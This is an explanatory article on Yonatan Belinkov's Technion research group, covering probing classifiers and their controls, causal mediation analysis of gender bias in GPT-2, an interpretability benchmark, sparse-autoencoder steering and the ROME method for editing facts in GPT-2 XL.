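# Yonatan Belinkov's research group at the Technion: probing, causal mediation and model editing

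## The group's question and the evidence from probing classifiers

Yonatan Belinkov is a computer scientist at the Technion, a technical university in Haifa, Israel. He leads a group that studies what happens inside language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Gemini. According to his Technion profile, he wrote his doctoral thesis at MIT under James Glass, on how translation and speech recognition networks represent language, and then worked at Harvard, mainly with Stuart Shieber. He received the doctorate in 2018, according to the Israel Young Academy, which elected him a member in 2026. He joined the Technion in October 2020 and spent the 2025–26 academic year as a visiting scholar at Harvard's Kempner Institute. In *Kempner Institute Welcomes Yonatan Belinkov and Daphna Weinshall as Visiting Scholars*, Lang (2025) quotes him as wanting to scale interpretability, the study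 of how models arrive at their outputs, up to "more realistic use cases". In Technion's *Meet Prof. Yonatan Belinkov* (2026), he says the purpose of the work is "to control these AI models" and make them more reliable. Controlling a model in this way requires knowing which parts of its computation produce a given behaviour. The group's earliest evidence came from small classifiers called probes, a method Belinkov later critiqued.

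### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A separate program first cuts a text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and the model looks up a list of numbers for each token. These lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer revises them. A token's list at a given layer is called its representation at that layer, and the individual numbers in it are called activations. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's representation into a probability for every token that could come next. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that models are trained on a large body of text to predict each next token from the ones before it.

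Each layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward layer. Attention heads move information between positions. For the model to continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is", the information that "keys" is plural has to reach the position of "cabinet", and an attention head can carry it there. The feed-forward layer, also called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each position separately. It multiplies the representation by a large table of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to the results, and multiplies by a second table to restore the original length. The intermediate values are the neurons. The numbers in the tables are the model's weights, which stay fixed after training, while the activations vary with the input. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes these components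 in technical detail.

Several experiments described below used an older design, the LSTM, which processes a sentence one word at a time and updates its representation after each word. Probing works the same way on LSTMs as on the newer design.

### How a probe works

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, defines the method starting from an original model f, which is trained on an original dataset D_O and maps an input x to a prediction. The representation of x at layer l is f_l(x). The probe g is a classifier that takes f_l(x) and predicts z, a property the researcher wants to look for. Training the probe requires a second dataset D_P, in which each input is labeled for z.

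Suppose the model f predicts whether a film review is positive, and z is the part of speech of each word. The researcher runs sentences with known part-of-speech tags through f without changing its weights, and saves the representation of every word at layer l. The researcher then trains the probe g on some of these representations and measures how often it predicts the right tag on the rest. The accuracy depends on f, g and the datasets D_O and D_P, and many of the problems with probing come from attributing the accuracy to f alone.

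Belinkov first used the method at length on machine translation. In *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017) trained LSTM translation systems on TED talks, froze them, and trained a probe with one hidden layer on the representations of the source words. For Arabic-to-English translation, the probe tagged 80.3% of words correctly when the system used whole words as input and 93.7% when it built words from characters. The probe was more accurate on representations from the first layer than on those from the second, even though adding the second layer improved the translations. Belinkov and colleagues inferred that lower layers deal with word structure and higher layers more with meaning.

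The probe did worse on the system translating Arabic into Hebrew than on the one translating it into English. This was surprising because Hebrew has a rich system of word forms, much like Arabic, which might have led the system to learn more about the structure of Arabic words. The probe also did worse on a network that merely copied Arabic sentences, almost perfectly, than on the translation systems.

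The 2017 paper treated probe accuracy as a "proxy" for the quality of the representations. Four years later, Belinkov quoted that phrase along with other early statements, then questioned their basis.

### What an accuracy figure can be compared with

A probe accuracy of 87.8%, the survey's example, means little on its own. Some researchers compare such a figure with the score from always guessing the most common label, others with the score of a probe on simpler word vectors or on a copy of f with random weights. Random networks are a demanding baseline because a probe can decode a good deal from them too. An upper bound, such as human performance, shows how much room is left for improvement.

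None of these comparisons settles whether the probe found the property in the representation or learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this. For every distinct word in the vocabulary they drew one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and kept it for all occurrences of that word, whatever the context. A probe can do well on this control task only by recognizing each word and memorizing its arbitrary tag. They then defined:

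selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Their experiments used ELMo, an LSTM-based language model from 2018. The figures are percentages, and the selectivity is in percentage points.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units, ELMo layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
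| One hidden layer of 10 units, ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear, ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The large nonlinear probe gains 0.1 points of accuracy on the real tags but loses 21.5 points of selectivity. It could have reached most of its score by memorizing words. The last row is more relevant to the 2017 paper, which also compared layers. ELMo's first layer has slightly higher accuracy on parts of speech, but its second layer has clearly higher selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that this may be because word identity is easier to read from the first layer. The 2017 comparison did not control for memorization, so memorization may account for some of the difference it found.

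Tiago Pimentel and colleagues proposed control functions as an alternative. They apply a function c to the representation h and compare the information about z before and after. The gain is I(z; h) − I(z; c(h)), where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Belinkov notes that later work found this criterion almost equivalent to selectivity in theory and in practice.

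Researchers also disagree about how powerful a probe should be. Pimentel and colleagues argued for the most complex probe available, since it gives the best estimate of all the information present. Advocates of linear probes want to know what information is easy to extract. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure both how much information is present and how easy it is to extract. They count the bits a sender who knows all the tags would need to transmit them to a receiver who has only the representations. In one version, the sender transmits the tags in blocks. After each block, both sides retrain the same probe on everything sent so far and use it to compress the next block. If the representations have a clear structure, the probe learns it from few examples and the remaining tags take few bits to send.

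On ELMo's first layer, their probe scored 97.5% on real tags and 91.9% on random ones, which looks like a modest gap. The code length, which includes the description of the probe itself, was 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones. The two measures can even give opposite results. On ELMo's word vectors, which don't yet include context, the probe did better on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), so selectivity would be negative, yet the real tags still had the shorter code, at 163 kilobits against 267. Code length was also stable across ten probe settings while accuracy was not, which is a fair argument for preferring it.

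### Whether the model uses what the probe finds

Better controls establish that a property is in the representation. But probing does not show that the original model, f, uses that property, because the researcher trains f separately from the probe, g. Belinkov regards this as a main limitation of the method.

Belinkov had helped to demonstrate the problem in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020), which studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. He and his colleagues took a standard collection of 392,702 training pairs and kept the 69,652 in which both sentences had a main verb in the past tense. Tense is constant in this control dataset, so it cannot help a model choose an answer. They trained one set of models on these pairs and another on an equally large random sample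 with mixed tenses, then probed both for tense. They did the same for the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the object.

With an LSTM that averages its states over the sentence, the tense probe scored 82.93% when tense could have been useful and 82.79% when it could not. Chance was 50%. The figures were 79.53% and 78.81% for subject number, and 76.11% and 75.48% for object number. In every model, the probe's accuracy fell by no more than about 2.6 points when the property could not have been useful. Memorized words cannot explain these results, because the words that carried the property in the probe's training data did not appear in its test data.

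Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the models started with. When the averaging LSTM started from random vectors instead, its tense accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Even then, models whose task used tense scored about the same as models whose task did not. In a final experiment on artificial strings of letters, Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter c at random, with no relation to the task, and a probe could still detect it well above chance. Smaller networks kept less of this useless information, which suggests that a network with spare capacity retains whatever is in its input. The study did not include transformers, and the experiment may be worth repeating on them, but whatever the architecture, the results are a counterexample to the inference that a model needs the information it encodes.

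The natural next step is to change the representation and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Belinkov's survey contrasts the conclusions of two well-known attempts.

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, studied an LSTM that had to choose between singular and plural verbs in sentences with distracting nouns between subject and verb. They trained probes to predict the verb's number from the network's state. On test sentences, they paused the network after the subject, measured the error in the probe's prediction, and changed the state slightly to reduce that error before letting the network continue. The network then chose the right verb in 85.4% of sentences, up from 78.1%. On grammatical but nonsensical sentences, accuracy rose from 70.7% to 75.6%. They concluded that probes can pick up features that the network uses.

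In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) instead removed information from BERT, a transformer trained to fill in hidden words. They trained a linear probe for a property, then deleted from the representation the directions that the probe relied on. They repeated this with new probes until none could do better than guessing the most common label, then passed the cleaned representation to BERT's word-prediction layer. Because any deletion might harm the model's predictions, they also deleted an equal number of random directions for comparison. All figures except the count of directions are percentages.

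| Property | Probe accuracy (commonest label) | Directions deleted | Words predicted, before | After deleting the property | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0 (11.4) | 738 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech | 92.3 (31.8) | 264 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 (86.1) | 133 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 (59.3) | 36 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

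A probe can tell well above chance where phrases begin, yet deleting that information doesn't reduce BERT's accuracy. Deleting part-of-speech information reduces it by a third. Across six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from deletion, although six is a small number for a correlation. Deleting dependency information also did harm, but this result is weaker than it looks because the deletion removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's representations, leaving little information of any kind. Deleting random dimensions did nearly as much harm.

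The phrase result also covers only BERT's last layer, with the word to be predicted left visible in the input, so it does not show that BERT ignores phrases. When Elazar and colleagues masked the word, as in BERT's training, deleting information about phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 for random deletion, and deletions in the middle layers had a larger effect. BERT may well use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and merely retain some information about them in the last.

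On this reading, the two studies are compatible. A network has to track number to choose a verb, and Giulianelli and colleagues showed that later computation responds to number by supplying the correct number from outside. Probe accuracy does not show whether a model needs some other property at some other layer, which is a separate question in each case.

Removal experiments can also be unreliable when the property being removed correlates with the model's main task, as Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) showed in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. For example, a classifier that predicts a person's profession from a text might have a representation with one dimension for profession and one for gender. A probe for gender should use only the gender dimension, but Kumar and colleagues proved that it may also use the profession dimension, even when the gender dimension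 alone gives perfect accuracy. The usual training methods favour the boundary with the widest margin between the two groups, and if profession also separates the hardest cases, a boundary that uses both dimensions has a wider margin.

Deleting the probe's direction then removes part of the profession information and mixes the rest with gender. In one example, a fair classifier that had never used gender begins to use it after the first deletion. Repeated deletions can shrink the representation towards zero. In experiments on four datasets, including sentence inference and Twitter posts, as the correlation grew, deletion removed more of the useful information, until the main classifier performed no better than chance.

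This matters for amnesic probing. If deleting part of speech makes BERT predict words worse, the deletion may also have removed correlated information. Elazar and colleagues partly anticipated this problem. They gave the deleted labels back, retrained the word-prediction layer, and recovered most of the lost performance for every property except dependency. That check is reassuring but incomplete, because the retrained layer could also have compensated for other damage. The null result for phrase starts is more reliable, because deleting too much would make a drop in performance more likely.

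### What the survey keeps

Belinkov's survey also criticises the design of probing experiments in two ways. First, researchers usually make claims about tasks ("translation requires knowledge of word structure") but test them on particular datasets, which may represent those tasks poorly. Models also tend to differ in both training data and architecture, so comparing two of them rarely isolates the effect of either. Second, researchers have to decide in advance what to look for. This restricts probing to properties for which labelled data exist, often only in English, and means it misses properties nobody thought of. Belinkov mentions one attempt to get around this, in which Julian Michael and colleagues let clusters emerge from the representations and found some categories that common datasets do not label.

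Belinkov concludes that absolute claims about the quality of a representation "seem difficult to make", but that with proper controls a researcher can make relative ones, such as that a property is easier to extract from one layer than from another. He recommends control tasks for properties of words, control datasets for properties of sentences, and interventions to find out what the model uses. His own group had by then turned to causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an effect passes through a chosen component. He also acknowledges that probing had led to few improvements in the models themselves, a shortcoming for a programme whose aim is control. The causal objection doesn't apply to probes used only for detection, for instance of hallucinations, because they can work whether or not the model relies on the signal.

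### The critique since 2025

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, describes probes as still among the most widely used tools in the field and repeats the warning about correlation. Hewitt and Liang's control has become common practice. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) applies it to newer language models and compares the selectivity of linear and nonlinear probes. It treats any drop in selectivity with the nonlinear probe as a sign that the extra capacity went into fitting spurious patterns.

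Belinkov pointed out that control tasks suit words better than sentences. Recent attempts to extend them beyond words have been only partly convincing. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), which studies models that answer multiple-choice questions about images, assigns a random answer letter to each of 191 questions. It reports selectivity above 25 points at one position in the models and under 10 at another. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles labels between whole sequences in small formal tasks, such as tracking whether a count is odd or even. The control stays at 50%, while the real probes come close to 100%.

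Hewitt and Liang's test worked because the same words appeared in training and testing, so a probe could score well by memorizing their labels. If each question or sequence occurs only once, memorizing does not help on the test items, and control accuracy will stay near chance however powerful the probe is. Selectivity is then little more than accuracy above chance. *Excess Separability* (2026) studies how to detect whether a model saw a benchmark's questions during training. Its standard is stricter, requiring both randomized labels and a comparison with the strongest classifier one can build from surface differences between the two sets of questions.

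The most direct recent test of the causal objection is in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026). The paper traces which internal features of Llama-3.2-1B, a small open transformer from Meta, feed a linear probe and which feed the model's output, then switches off those that feed only the probe. Removing about 244 features for toxicity moved the probe's score from +0.43 to −0.10, and removing about 168 for sentiment moved it from −0.47 to +2.40. In both cases the probe's classification reversed, but none of the model's outputs flipped. The unchanged outputs are partly unsurprising because the method leaves out every feature traced to the output. For truthfulness, the removal hardly moved the probe's score, so the unchanged outputs there are uninformative. But for toxicity and sentiment, features that the model's output did not depend on contributed enough to the probe's score to change its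 classification.

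## Evidence from changing activations with causal mediation analysis

Causal mediation analysis measures how a component of a model affects its output, rather than what a probe can find in the model's representations. The researcher changes the input and measures how much of the resulting change in output passes through a chosen component. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) first applied the method to language models. Belinkov was one of its three equal lead authors.

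### Direct and indirect effects

The method comes from statistics. In its standard example, a drug treats a disease but also gives some patients headaches. Those patients take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The drug therefore has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin, which is the mediator. Comparing treated with untreated patients gives only the total of the two effects.

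Separating the two effects requires knowing how the same patient would have done on the drug without the extra aspirin, or on the aspirin without the drug. No patient can both take a drug and not take it, so medical researchers compare different people and make assumptions about how similar they are. But a trained network can process the same sentence under both conditions, and a researcher can copy a single activation from one run into the other.

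Vig and colleagues gave models prompts such as "The nurse said that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. Their measure of bias, y, is the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype divided by the probability of the one that fits it. A value below 1 means the model favours the stereotype. For the nurse prompt, the probabilities were 3.1% for "he" and 22.4% for "she", so y was about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changed the probabilities to 31.5% and 2.4%, which raised y to about 13.1.

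The mediator might be one neuron at the position of the word "nurse". (Vig and colleagues call every number in a representation a neuron, which is a wider use of the word than the one given earlier, and most of the work below does the same.) Write y(A, B) for the ratio when the prompt contains word A and the neuron has the value it takes with word B. The three effects are then:

total effect = y(man, man) / y(nurse, nurse) − 1

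natural direct effect = y(man, nurse) / y(nurse, nurse) − 1

natural indirect effect = y(nurse, man) / y(nurse, nurse) − 1

The total effect is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To measure the direct effect, the researcher changes the input from "nurse" to "man" but holds the neuron at its "nurse" value, so the change affects the output through every path except that neuron. To measure the indirect effect, the researcher keeps "nurse" in the input and sets only the neuron to its "man" value. For example, if that raised y from 0.14 to 0.21, the neuron's indirect effect would be 0.5. Vig and colleagues averaged each effect over many prompts.

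### Gender bias in GPT-2

The researchers worked mainly with GPT-2, a family of OpenAI models from 2019 that are much smaller than current models. To study neurons, they combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions to make 2,873 prompts. To study attention heads, they adapted two existing datasets, Winobias and Winogender, in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. One prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". It can continue with "was caring", which fits the nurse, or "was screaming", which fits the farmer. For these prompts, they changed the input by replacing "she" with "he".

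| Model | Parameters (millions) | Total effect, Winobias | Total effect, Winogender | Total effect, professions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, random weights | 117 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| GPT-2 distilled | 82 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 130.86 |
| GPT-2 small | 117 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 112.28 |
| GPT-2 medium | 345 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 115.95 |
| GPT-2 large | 774 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 96.86 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,558 | 1.05 | 0.34 | 225.22 |

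The effects are close to zero in the untrained model, so training produces them. They mostly grow with model size on Winobias and Winogender, but don't follow size closely on the professions. Vig and colleagues calculated the Winobias and Winogender figures after removing prompts with negative or weak total effects. Without this filtering, the Winobias effects are smaller but still grow with model size, from 0.12 for GPT-2 small to 0.66 for GPT-2 XL.

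The professions figures also include an effect that isn't bias, because "The man said that he" is ordinary English. A model that gave "he" and "she" equal odds after "nurse" would still have a total effect of about 12 in the example above. Some of the neurons this experiment identifies may simply encode the gender of the word "man". The pronoun swap is cleaner in this respect, since a model that ignored the pronoun's gender would score zero.

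In GPT-2 small, changing 10 of the 144 attention heads had as large an effect on Winobias as changing all of them. The first six heads that the search selected were in layers 4 and 5 of 12. One of the most influential heads directed attention from the pronoun to the person who fits the stereotype, and another directed it to the person who doesn't. This is good evidence that the effect is concentrated, but the other 134 heads can still matter. Many heads reduced the effect, so changing all 144 gives a net effect, which ten heads that all increase the effect can match.

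Changing 4% of the neurons was enough to match the full effect, and 57% of those neurons were in the initial word vectors or the first layer. This concentration in the early layers partly follows from the design, because the researchers changed neurons only at the position of the profession, and replacing the whole word vector there is the same as replacing the word. By the later layers, attention heads may already have copied the word's gender to other positions, which this intervention doesn't change.

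The effects of individual heads roughly added up to the effect of changing all heads together, with a gap of at most 11.3%. In GPT-2 small, however, the effects of individual neurons summed to only 4.0, while changing all neurons at once had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons amplify each other. The metric may account for some of this, because ratios multiply. If two neurons each double y independently of the other, each has an effect of 1, but together they quadruple y, which is an effect of 3. However, Vig and colleagues report that their results held up under other metrics, including differences between probabilities.

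They also found that, for gender bias in GPT-2, the direct and indirect effects of attention heads nearly summed to the total effect. This always happens in a linear system, but a neural network is not linear. For example, if an output is 1 only when both the input and the mediator have changed, and 0 otherwise, the direct and indirect effects are both 0 but the total effect is 1. The effects sum to the total only if changing the mediator makes the same difference whether or not the rest of the input has changed, which was approximately true for these heads. The effects may not sum this way for other behaviours.

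### Choosing what to change

The results depend on several choices that the method leaves to the researcher, including which output to measure. Vig and colleagues tried different ways of scoring multi-word continuations on the masked model BERT-large, and the effect looked concentrated in a few heads with one scoring method and spread out with another. The pattern across layers also varied between models. In Transformer-XL, neuron effects grew over the first third of the layers instead of falling.

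How the two inputs differ matters as much. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey that Belinkov co-wrote, gives the example of "The key" and "The keys". Comparing the two reveals components that respond to grammatical number, but not others that the model also needs to choose a verb. The survey describes the method as having high precision and low recall.

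A third difficulty is that other components may compensate. Researchers have found that other attention heads can do this when one is switched off, so the measured effect may understate what that head normally does. Altered activations can also be unlike anything the model normally produces. Researchers commonly remove a neuron by setting it to zero, which may be far from its usual value. Mueller and colleagues regard using the neuron's average as more principled. Vig and colleagues copied values from a real run, which is better still, although putting one value from the "man" run among thousands from the "nurse" run may create a combination that no sentence would produce.

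As for which mediator to choose, Mueller and colleagues answer that it depends on the goal:

- To find out roughly where something happens, a search over neurons, heads or whole layers may be enough. These are part of the model and easy to list, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.
- To test a specific hypothesis about how the model solves a task, they suggest searching for a direction or group of directions in the representation that plays the hypothesized role. This requires having the right hypothesis in the first place.
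- To explain a behaviour without a hypothesis, they suggest letting an algorithm find fine-grained directions by itself. Someone then has to label these, and they may not reflect the model's actual computation.

This is sensible advice, but it doesn't settle whether one method is better than another at the same job. The survey noted that most studies invented their own evaluations, and it called for standard ones.

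### A common benchmark

Many of the same researchers built a benchmark the following year, *MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025). It compares methods on four tasks: identifying who received an object in a sentence, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The researchers used four open models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, and kept part of the test data private.

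The benchmark's first track is about circuits. A circuit is a set of components, and connections between them, that is supposed to produce a behaviour by itself. To test one, the researcher replaces everything outside it with activations from a contrasting input and computes

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

where m measures the preference for the right answer over the answer to the contrasting input. A value of 1 means that the circuit behaves like the full model. Mueller and colleagues compute this at many circuit sizes and derive two scores. One rewards circuits that perform the task well. The other measures the distance from the full model's behaviour, so 0 is best, and a circuit that leaves out the components that hurt performance loses points.

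The exact method, which Vig and colleagues used, takes a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients, which describe how sensitive the output is to small changes. A refined version, which Michael Hanna, Sandro Pezzelle and Belinkov proposed in 2024, averages over several steps between the two inputs and performed best overall. On the task of identifying who received the object, its distance score in GPT-2 was 0.03, against 0.75 for random circuits. On the harder science questions in Llama, it was 0.22, against 0.74. Surprisingly, the exact method was not always better. It scored 0.02 in GPT-2 but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5, where the approximation scored 0.02. Mueller and colleagues ran the exact method on fewer examples because it is slow. They also note that it measures the effect of changing one connection at a time, which may not predict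 the effect of changing many together. The gap between single and joint neuron effects in GPT-2 is consistent with this.

The second track tests whether a method can find a particular variable inside a model. For example, a person carries a one when adding 17 + 25, but not when adding 30 + 47. If certain activations hold the carried digit, copying them from the second sum into the first should change the model's answer from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of such interventions that give the expected answer, here averaged over layers in Llama-3.1.

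| What the researcher copies | Continent of a city | Carried digit | Position of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions trained for the variable | 75 | 54 | 77 |
| Selected neurons | 68 | 47 | 66 |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 64 | 38 | 58 |
| The whole representation | 53 | 35 | 46 |

Distributed alignment search scored highest, which is unsurprising because it learns its directions by maximizing this same score on training examples. The result for sparse autoencoders, which did no better than ordinary neurons, is more informative. These networks re-express a representation as a much longer list of features, most of them zero, in the hope that each feature stands for one concept. Every method had some trouble finding the carried digit, and Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not have such a variable at all.

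BlackboxNLP, a yearly workshop on interpreting language models, turned the benchmark into a competition. The workshop began in 2018, and Giulianelli and colleagues presented their LSTM study there that year. Belinkov co-edited the 2020 proceedings and helped run the 2025 competition. BlackboxNLP also lists him as an organizer for 2026.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes ten methods from four teams. There was no clear winner on circuits. A team that averaged several existing methods had the best performance scores. A Technion team that included two of the organizers, Belinkov and Dana Arad, did especially well on distance from the full model by discarding connections whose effect changed sign between samples of the data. But most of its gains over the baselines were about 0.01, and on Llama's multiple-choice questions it scored 0.45,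 far worse than the best overall baseline's 0.14.

Only one team entered the second track. It added nonlinear functions to distributed alignment search and raised the score for continents from 75 to 84, but its score for the carried digit was 53, no better than before. Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible nonlinear method can find almost any variable, even one the model doesn't have. They call for controls similar to the control tasks that exposed this problem in probes.

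The 2026 BlackboxNLP workshop, scheduled for late October in Budapest, invited submissions to a new track on reproducibility and reliability, with a challenge for researchers who wanted to re-examine published results. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes similar calls elsewhere in the field for reproducible, falsifiable claims.

### Features that respond and features that steer

The benchmark's poor result for sparse autoencoders concerned known variables. People also use sparse autoencoders to steer a model, strengthening one feature while the model runs to push its output towards a concept. Researchers usually choose the feature based on the texts that activate it most. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that this is the wrong way to choose.

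An autoencoder's encoder turns a representation into feature activations. Its decoder rebuilds the representation as a sum of directions, one per feature, weighted by those activations. Multiplying a feature's direction by the model's output table gives the tokens that the feature should promote. Arad and colleagues take the top 20 and compute two scores. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they strengthen the feature while the model reads "In my experience," and measure how probable the highest-ranked token on the list becomes.

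Belinkov's group scored 100 random features from every layer of two Gemma-2 models. High input scores were common in the first half of the layers and high output scores in the last third, but few features had both. One feature in layer 8 responded to the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Strengthening it moderately had no effect, and strengthening it a lot made the model repeat "school". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 for "hair". Strengthening it made the model write fluent sentences about a girl's messy hair.

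Keeping only features with high output scores roughly doubled the number of intended words in the generated text. This result is partly circular because the output score and the word count use the same 20 tokens. A better test is AxBench, a benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues in which another language model judges whether the text contains the concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions. Sparse autoencoders had done badly on AxBench, but with the filter their average score rose from the published 0.191 to 0.546 at layer 20 of the larger Gemma model, and from 0.140 to 0.470 at layer 31.

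This is the source of the two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues report, but the filter accounts for only part of it. Their rerun of the test without the filter already scored 0.293 and 0.387, so the filter improved the scores by factors of about 1.9 and 1.2. AxBench also pairs each concept with one feature, so discarding features seems to discard concepts too, and the filtered average may cover an easier set. Asking the model for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07, roughly twice the filtered scores.

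There is better support for the narrower finding that what activates a feature is a poor guide to what the feature does. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) compares several steering methods and tasks and finds that choosing features by how strongly their activations correlate with a behaviour gives suboptimal steering. It also reports that features pointing in nearly the same direction as a probe for the behaviour tend to steer about equally well, and suggests adding such features to the selection.

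## Evidence from editing weights and the dispute over localization

Editing a model's weights could correct it permanently, because a changed weight affects every later run, while a changed activation affects only the run in which it is changed. Weight editing also seemed to offer a test of localization, the claim that a fact or behaviour depends on particular components of a model. If a fact is stored in certain weights, rewriting them should change that fact and little else. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), a team led by Kevin Meng at MIT and David Bau at Northeastern University, with Belinkov as a co-author, first looked for the components that matter when a model recalls a fact, then edited one of them.

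### Causal tracing

The paper treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object: the Space Needle, its location, Seattle. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", GPT-2 XL should continue with "Seattle". Causal tracing, a form of mediation analysis, looks for the representations that carry this answer. It takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and the researchers save every representation.
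2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the word vectors of the subject, so the model loses information about the Space Needle and "Seattle" becomes less probable.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but reset one representation, at one token and one layer, to its clean value. The rest of the computation continues from there.

Here the total effect is how much the probability of "Seattle" drops from the clean run to the corrupted one. A representation's indirect effect is how much of that lost probability returns when the representation is restored.

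Over 1,000 factual statements, the average total effect in GPT-2 XL was 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single representation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half. This effect at the subject was a new finding. Representations in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, which is unsurprising because the model's answer is computed from them. At the last subject token, the contributions of the MLP layers peaked at 6.6 points and those of attention at 1.6.

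Meng and colleagues also restored a representation while holding the MLP layers at that token to their corrupted outputs. Representations in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those in higher layers mostly kept theirs. Holding the attention layers to their corrupted outputs did not produce this difference between lower and higher layers. They inferred that middle MLP layers take in a representation of the subject and add stored information about it, which attention in higher layers then copies to the end of the prompt.

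The evidence is less precise about layers than about tokens. To measure the MLP contributions, Meng and colleagues restored ten neighbouring layers together. *But is it really in Rome?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the method therefore doesn't point to a single layer, and that traces differ considerably between prompts. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well, and did not claim that each fact has its own layer.

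### Writing a fact into one layer

To test this, they developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which writes one new fact into one layer. ROME treats the second table of weights in an MLP layer, W, as a memory that stores values under keys. The key k is the list of neuron activations that enters the table, and the value is the output, Wk. Under this interpretation, the key identifies the subject and the value encodes the model's information about it. Editing the model to place the Space Needle in Paris takes three steps.

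The first step is to find the subject's key, k\*. The researchers run the model on "Space Needle" 50 times, each time with a different short random text before it, and average the neuron activations at the last token of the name.

The second step is to find a value, v\*, that represents the new fact. With the model's weights still unchanged, gradient descent searches for an output of the MLP layer that would make the model answer "Paris". A penalty discourages changes to how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the Space Needle remains the same kind of thing in a different city.

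The third step changes the table:

new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The difference v\* − Wk\* is what the current output lacks. The researchers estimate C, a summary of the keys that the layer normally receives, from Wikipedia text. Multiplying (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ by an incoming key gives a number that measures how closely that key resembles k\*, with less weight on patterns that many keys share. The layer's output changes in proportion to this number. For k\* itself, the change is exactly the missing amount, and for most other keys it should be small. The update is called "rank-one" because it is a single column multiplied by a single row.

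Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset they built from 21,919 false statements. An edit succeeds if the new answer becomes more probable than the true one. The dataset also checks whether the edit carries over to paraphrases and whether similar subjects keep their true answers. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three percentages, which is low if any of them is low. These are the results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 records:

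| Method | Edit succeeds | Paraphrases | Similar subjects unchanged | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

Ordinary fine-tuning spread the new answer to other subjects, and constrained fine-tuning often failed on paraphrases. ROME largely avoided both problems. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model generated text saying that he invented the first vaccine, but it gave astronomy as the physicist Robert Millikan's field, as it had before the edit.

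They also tried ROME at many layers and tokens. It worked best at the last token of the subject, and edits in the middle layers carried over best to paraphrases, with a peak at layer 18. This matched the averages from causal tracing, and they took it as confirmation that the middle MLP layers store facts.

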